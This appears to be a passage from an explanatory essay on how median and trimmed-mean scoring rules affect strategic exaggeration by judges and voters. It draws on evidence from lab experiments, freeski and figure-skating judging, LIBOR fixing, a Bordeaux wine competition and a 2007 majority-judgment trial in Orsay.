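Turnout in Karlsruhe was very different from this. Every group had at least two voters, and the median groups averaged more than four. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, because averaging the two middle votes is not strategy-proof and the students didn't know one another's peaks. For that version of the median, Müller finds that if people decide whether to take part and then see who else has joined, either one person votes or almost everyone does. An average of 4.4 out of 17 is far from both. Some students evidently voted for reasons other than their effect on the result.

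Organisers who appoint and pay a fixed panel can avoid the problem by requiring every judge to submit a grade. The problem matters more when anyone may submit a rating, as on a public website.

### Assigned peaks, small stakes and budgets

The laboratory experiments paid participants according to how close the result was to their target grade, which made their preferences single-peaked. The experiments therefore test whether people find a good report when the median's guarantee applies, but not how often judges have one of the 688 rankings of six grades for which the guarantee fails. In the field vote, people had their own preferences, but the researchers had to rely on what voters said those preferences were.

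The stakes were also small. In the three-project experiment, a participant earned 2 euros in a round if the result was exactly at his peak, but the payment fell steeply with distance. He earned 17 cents if the differences between the result and his peak added up to 100 points, and 22 cents if they added up to 60. In Cyprus, the experimenters paid for ten of the 80 rounds, at one euro for every 80 points, so moving the result ten points closer in one round was worth about 1.6 cents on average. Some participants may therefore have voted carelessly or for amusement. A judge has far more reason to look for a useful lie when a compatriot could win a medal, but also more reason to avoid one when he must defend his grade in public.

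All the experiments used amounts of money or positions on a fine numerical scale. Puppe and Rollmann counted a vote as honest only if all three amounts matched the participant's peak exactly, so someone who rounded 12/78/10 to 10/80/10 counted as dishonest. A scale of six grades leaves less room for small deviations. If the grades are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, each step is 20 points. In Cyprus, the average misreport under the median was 12.5 points, though the outermost voters' average was 18.6, almost a full step.

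Participants didn't grade competing candidates in any of the experiments, so the results don't show whether people would notice the opportunities to exaggerate that arise when medians determine a ranking.

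## Scores from real judging panels

A judge at an international sports competition may want one of the athletes to win, and his colleagues, his federation and the public can often see his scores. Economists can't observe his peak, but they know which country he represents, so they look for exaggeration by comparing the score he gives a compatriot with the scores the other judges give the same performance.

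### A rule change in freeski halfpipe

In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks as they descend a long channel of snow, and each judge gives every run a whole-number score up to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, panels had five judges and the result was the mean of their scores. Since then, panels have had six or occasionally seven judges, and the International Ski Federation has dropped the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) used this change to study whether trimming makes judges more honest, as well as limiting the damage when they are dishonest.

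The data set contains 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games from 2012/13 to 2023/24, excluding 2020/21, when the pandemic disrupted the calendar. The rules require every judge on a panel to represent a different country, so a skier has at most one compatriot among the judges. About half of the runs had a compatriot judge. The table gives the average scores for those runs.

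| | Compatriot judge | Other judges on the same panels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, plain mean | 56.94 | 56.51 | 0.43 |
| Men, trimmed mean | 53.83 | 53.93 | −0.10 |
| Women, plain mean | 61.39 | 60.81 | 0.58 |
| Women, trimmed mean | 60.17 | 59.96 | 0.21 |

A strict judge will seem to favour his compatriots less than he really does. Krumer and colleagues therefore also estimated favouritism with a regression that compares scores within each run and adjusts for each judge's strictness in each season.

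| Runs | Favouritism under the plain mean | Change | Favouritism under the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | −0.240 | 0.125 |
| Men | 0.343 | −0.236 | 0.107 |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | −0.530 | 0.105 |
| Women | 0.384 | −0.213 | 0.171 |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | −0.009 | 0.468 |

Under the plain mean, judges gave their compatriots about a third of a point more than their colleagues did, which added about 0.07 points to the result. This favouritism was statistically significant but modest, at about a sixth of the usual spread of judges' scores for a run, compared with about a quarter in dressage and almost half in figure skating.

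Under the trimmed mean, the estimate is a third as large and no longer distinguishable from zero. The change of −0.240 isn't statistically significant either, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.57 points to a rise of about 0.09, so it doesn't establish that favouritism fell. Krumer and colleagues also split the data by sex, stage of the competition and whether the scores were high or low. Among these overlapping groups, the change is significant at the 5% level only in the men's finals. In the women's finals, favouritism hardly changed. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judging may be more subjective in women's events, but they can't test this.

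They also counted how often the compatriot gave the highest score on the panel. An unbiased judge would do so 20% of the time on a panel of five and 16.7% on a panel of six. Under the plain mean the figure was about 28% for both sexes. Under the trimmed mean it was 19.4% for men, which could be chance, and 21.2% for women, which is still significantly above the unbiased rate.

### What else changed on the slopes

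The panels grew from five judges to six in the same season that trimming began. Krumer and colleagues calculate how far this could shrink the measured gap if no judge changed his behaviour. At most, it would shrink by 20%, or 0.07 points. That would happen if the sixth judge always gave the same score as the compatriot, since he is one of the five judges with whom the compatriot is compared. The estimated fall was 66%, but a fall of 20% is well within the estimate's margin of error.

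In 2019/20, one season after trimming began, the federation added an automatic alert for scores that are unusually far apart. Before that, a head judge watched for them without automatic help. Only one season therefore had trimming without the alert, and the estimates combine it with the later ones. Krumer and colleagues note that the scores for a run did not become less spread out after the alert was added. This is only weak evidence that the alert left judges' scoring unchanged, because the spread is about two points and a judge could stop adding a third of a point without visibly reducing it.

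The judges also differed between the two periods. The data include 29 judges from the earlier period and 38 from the later one, but only 55 in all, so just 12 worked under both rules. Favouritism might have fallen because the new judges were fairer, even if none of the old ones behaved differently. Adjusting for each judge's strictness doesn't rule this out, since a strict judge and a lenient one can favour their compatriots equally.

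Snowboard halfpipe could help separate these explanations because, as Krumer and colleagues mention, it has always used trimming. If favouritism also fell there after 2018, the new freeski rule would be an unlikely cause.

The rule is also a trimmed mean, not a median. The theorems on strategy-proofness don't predict less favouritism under either rule, because a partisan judge most prefers a final score of 100. The freeski data can show only whether a judge exaggerates less when exaggeration has less effect.

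Suppose four judges give a run 86, 86, 87 and 88, and the skier's compatriot thinks it deserves 87. Under the plain mean the result is 86.8, and he can raise it to 89.4 by reporting 100. If a sixth judge gives 87 and the highest and lowest scores are dropped, the result is 86.75 when the compatriot reports 87, and 87 when he reports 88 or more. Trimming therefore removes any further gain from exaggerating by more than one point, but the first extra point now adds 0.25 to the result instead of 0.2. Because the favouritism in the data was small to begin with, the judges' reduced influence does not easily explain why it would fall by two thirds.

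### Ski jumping and figure skating

Ski jumping judges still favoured their compatriots after years of trimmed scoring. Five judges score each jump, and the organisers drop the highest and lowest scores and add up the other three. Science Norway describes an earlier study in which Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski examined 76,775 of these scores from 203 competitions between 2010/11 and 2016/17. They found favouritism throughout, and more of it among judges from more corrupt countries, although all the judges worked under the same rule. Their sample is almost five times the size of the freeski study's sample from its trimmed period, so they could detect a smaller bias, and the two sports may differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest.

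Figure skating comes closer to a test of the median. According to Balinski and Laraki, until 2004 the sport ranked skaters by the median of points based on each judge's placements, with special rules for ties. It also had the most notorious judging scandals, at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics.

*How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) summarises the economist's research on ski jumping and figure skating. A skater with a compatriot on the panel received higher scores from that judge and, on average, from the other judges too. Skaters even benefited when a compatriot sat on the panel for a different event. Zitzewitz concludes that judges were trading votes, and that these trades accounted for most of the advantage of having a compatriot judge. The median's guarantee against manipulation by groups doesn't cover such trades.

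Zitzewitz's earlier paper, *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), argues that both sports, especially figure skating, dropped too many extreme scores. Dropping them discards information and may make vote trading easier, probably because a majority can dictate the median, whereas the other judges can still shift the mean and make a deal less certain to succeed.

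When a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges slightly lowered their scores for that jumper, enough to cancel the advantage. Zitzewitz attributes this to a taste for fairness. The larger study of later seasons found no significant evidence of such corrections.

Zitzewitz attributes much of the difference between the sports to how judges are chosen. The international ski federation picked the Olympic ski jumping judges and tended to choose the least biased, so judges showed less favouritism at minor competitions, where they were still hoping for selection. National federations picked the skating judges and tended to choose the most biased, who favoured their compatriots more at minor competitions.

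After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge gave which score. It argued that a judge could then break a corrupt deal without his partners finding out. It also began dropping three of the 12 scores at random, which, as Zitzewitz points out, amounts to adding a random number to the average. Favouritism grew by about 20% once the scores were anonymous. The union changed the scoring criteria and the size of the panels around the same time, so anonymity may not account for all of the increase.

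### A trimmed mean for interest rates

Banks had far more money at stake when they set LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, a benchmark interest rate used in financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow. The compilers dropped roughly the top and bottom quarters of the reports and averaged the rest. Regulators later penalised several banks for trying to manipulate the rate. Barclays paid 200 million dollars to a US regulator, and UBS paid 1.5 billion.

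A bank whose contracts paid more when the benchmark rate rose wanted the rate higher, as a partisan judge wants a higher score, and had no particular rate in mind. In September 2008, Deutsche Bank calculated that it could gain or lose 68 million euros if the benchmark rates moved by one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point.

Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, recalculated the benchmarks under other rules. In their example from 29 June 2012, seven banks reported rates for Australian dollars of 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 per cent. For a panel this small, the compilers dropped one report at each end and averaged the rest, which gave 4.004. If the lowest bank had reported 4.03 instead, the rule would have dropped its report, but the result would still have risen by 0.8 basis points, because 4.03 would have replaced 3.99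 in the average. The median would have risen by 1 basis point and the plain mean by almost 1.9.

Eisl and colleagues repeated this exercise for 1,895 days between January 2005 and June 2012, changing the lowest one, two or three reports each day to match the highest. The table gives the average effect in basis points for three panels of different sizes. The third panel is for Euribor, a similar benchmark for euro loans that drops only about 15% of the reports at each end.

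| Benchmark | Banks reporting | Banks misreporting | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR, Australian dollars | 7–8 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| | | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| LIBOR, US dollars | 16–18 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor | 37 or more | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The median does best against a single bank on every panel, and against three banks on the two larger ones. On the smallest panel, three colluding banks reverse the order. That panel has seven banks, so the three need only one more report at the top to make a majority, and the median jumps to the highest rate that anyone reported. On the June day in the example, the median would have risen by 3 basis points, compared with 2 for the trimmed mean. Most grading panels are closer in size to the Australian dollar panel than to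 Euribor.

The published version, *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2017), also concludes that other rules could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. These calculations use reports that the banks made under the trimmed mean. As Krumer and colleagues point out, the banks might have reported differently under a different rule.

Eisl and colleagues cite evidence from Snider and Youle (2010) that banks took the trimming rule into account, as their reports clustered around the cut-off points. This makes sense if larger lies are riskier, because a bank gains nothing by lying more than it needs to get its report dropped. A freeski judge who can guess his colleagues' scores has the same reason to stop at the highest of them.

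The banks also changed their behaviour while the rule stayed the same. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* examines LIBOR reports from 2001 to 2012 and finds stronger signs of manipulation among the banks that regulators later punished. The signs disappear for all banks after the investigations that began in 2010. The paper attributes this to the threat of large penalties and the loss of reputation.

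### Why freeski judges exaggerated less than students

In the Cyprus experiment, dropping one vote at each end barely reduced exaggeration. In Krumer and colleagues' study of judging on the slopes, estimated favouritism fell by two thirds after the organisers did the same. Neither change is statistically significant, though the field result looks far more encouraging. The two results also rest on different measures. The experimenters had assigned the students' peaks, so they could measure exaggeration directly. Krumer and colleagues could measure only how far a judge's score for a compatriot exceeded what the other judges' scores and his usual strictness would predict.

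The freeski judges exaggerated much less than the students in the experiment, even under the plain mean. A judge who cared only about his compatriot's result would have given him 100 for every run, as students with high peaks often did. Something other than the averaging rule was already restraining the judges. They need a licence and an appointment from the federation, the rules tell them to disregard nationality, and the official results list every judge's scores, whereas the students risked nothing by voting 100.

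Krumer and colleagues suggest that trimming makes judges more concerned about their reputations. The official results strike out the dropped scores, so anyone can see which judges were at the extremes. A judge who wants to look impartial would rather have his score count, and his best chance of that is to report what he thinks the run is worth. But a judge trying to help a compatriot would still give the highest score, even though the rule drops it.

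The evidence from skating and LIBOR supports the general idea that scrutiny matters, but it offers less support for the idea that striking out scores makes the difference. Freeski judges' names and scores were already public before 2018. On a panel of six, the rule drops two scores for every run, so even an unbiased judge has his score dropped a third of the time, and a single dropped score is not embarrassing. Only a pattern of high scores for compatriots would be, and anyone could have found that pattern in the old results.

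Eisl and colleagues found that banks moved in and out of LIBOR's trimmed range so often, and had such varied reasons to do so, that the visible reports alone could hardly prove manipulation. Outsiders did not know which banks stood to gain from a higher rate, but they do know a freeski judge's country, and so which skiers the judge might favor.

Concern for reputation could also make judges less honest by leading them to give the score they expect from their colleagues. Krumer and colleagues' figures show no sign of this. In runs with a compatriot on the panel, the spread of scores rose slightly for both men and women after trimming began.

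If organisers replaced the trimmed mean with the median, the results sheet would no longer single out two extreme scores. Every score but the middle one would be left out, so being left out would not suggest that a judge was unfair. If concern for reputation improved the freeski judges' scores, the improvement might not carry over to the median.

### Verbal grades in a wine competition

There is less evidence about panels that use the median with grades in words, and nobody has compared their results with those of a similar panel that used the mean, but the trials show how people use such scales. Balinski and Laraki tested majority judgment, their method of ranking by median grades, at *Les citadelles du vin*, a wine competition held near Bordeaux in June 2006. Sixty judges, mostly in juries of five, graded 1,247 wines.

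The competition normally uses a tasting sheet on which judges give points for 14 attributes of each wine, and the total decides whether it gets a gold, silver or bronze medal, or none. Balinski and Laraki report strong evidence that judges decide on the medal first and then choose points that add up to it. For the trial, the judges also gave each wine a single grade of Excellent, Very good, Good, Average or Mediocre. They preferred this to the sheet.

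In a preliminary evaluation, the wine expert Jacques Blouin concluded that the median grades distinguished the wines correctly. But 97% of the grades fell on only three of the five levels, and he recommended a longer scale. Balinski and Laraki infer that judges avoid the highest and lowest grades. With only three levels in regular use, hundreds of wines must share each median. That is enough to award medals, but a full ranking would depend almost entirely on the tie-break.

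The narrow range also suggests that few wine judges were exaggerating, since a judge trying to raise a wine's result would have graded it Excellent. This is weak evidence about the median's effect, because the judges may have had no favourites.

### Verbal grades in an election

Voters do have favourites, and they used the extremes of the scale much more. In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) describe a trial in Orsay, near Paris, during the first round of the French presidential election on 22 April 2007. After voting officially, people in three precincts could grade all 12 candidates on the scale from Reject to Excellent. About 74% took part, and 1,733 ballots were valid.

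On average, voters gave Reject to 4.6 candidates and Excellent to 0.7. Nearly half didn't give Excellent to anyone, and a third gave their highest grade to two or more candidates. Only 14% used all six grades, but almost three quarters used four or five.

The simplest way to exaggerate is to give one candidate Excellent and the rest Reject. Only about 3% of the ballots used two grades or fewer, so very few voters can have done this. This is some evidence against the worry that voters would name a single favourite, as many did under Bucklin voting. However, the trial had no effect on who became president, and Balinski and Laraki say that some people would have voted strategically if it had.

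In the official vote in these precincts, Ségolène Royal came first, Nicolas Sarkozy second and François Bayrou third. All three had a median grade of Good, but the tie-break put Bayrou ahead of Royal and Sarkozy. Jean-Marie Le Pen, fourth in the official vote, came last in the ranking by grades because 74% of the ballots gave him Reject.

The ballots seem to reflect what voters thought. If everyone had voted for whichever of Royal and Sarkozy they graded higher, with ties split evenly, Royal would have won 52.3% of the vote in the three precincts. In the run-off two weeks later she won 51.3% there.

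Balinski and Laraki also asked whether the voters shared a common understanding of the grades, which a median of grades requires. They found that the average ballot used each grade about as often in one precinct as in another, and that random samples of the ballots gave similar averages. Random samples of the same ballots would give similar averages whether or not voters understood the grades the same way. Similar use across precincts does not show that two neighbours mean the same thing by Good, since each precinct may have the same mix of strict and lenient voters.

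The question on the ballot also matters. In a March 2007 poll, 60% of respondents said Bayrou would make a good president and 49% said the same of Royal, but when asked who they wanted to win, respondents favored Royal by 36% to 33%. The Orsay ballot asked what kind of president each candidate would be, but voters with something to gain might have graded according to who they wanted to win.

To see how much exaggeration could have changed the result, Balinski and Laraki looked at the 33% of voters who graded Royal above Bayrou. More than a quarter of these voters could not have helped her by exaggerating, because they had already graded Royal above Good and Bayrou below it. Balinski and Laraki assumed that between a quarter and a half of the others exaggerated, depending on how large a difference they saw between the two candidates. Bayrou stayed ahead, with 42.2% of voters grading him above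 Good against 42.0% for Royal.

That margin is too small to be reassuring. One group in the calculation is the 6.3% of voters who gave Royal Excellent and Bayrou Very good. Balinski and Laraki assumed that a third of them would lower Bayrou's grade. If two fifths had done so, Royal would have won. The calculation also leaves out Bayrou's supporters, who could have exaggerated in the other direction.
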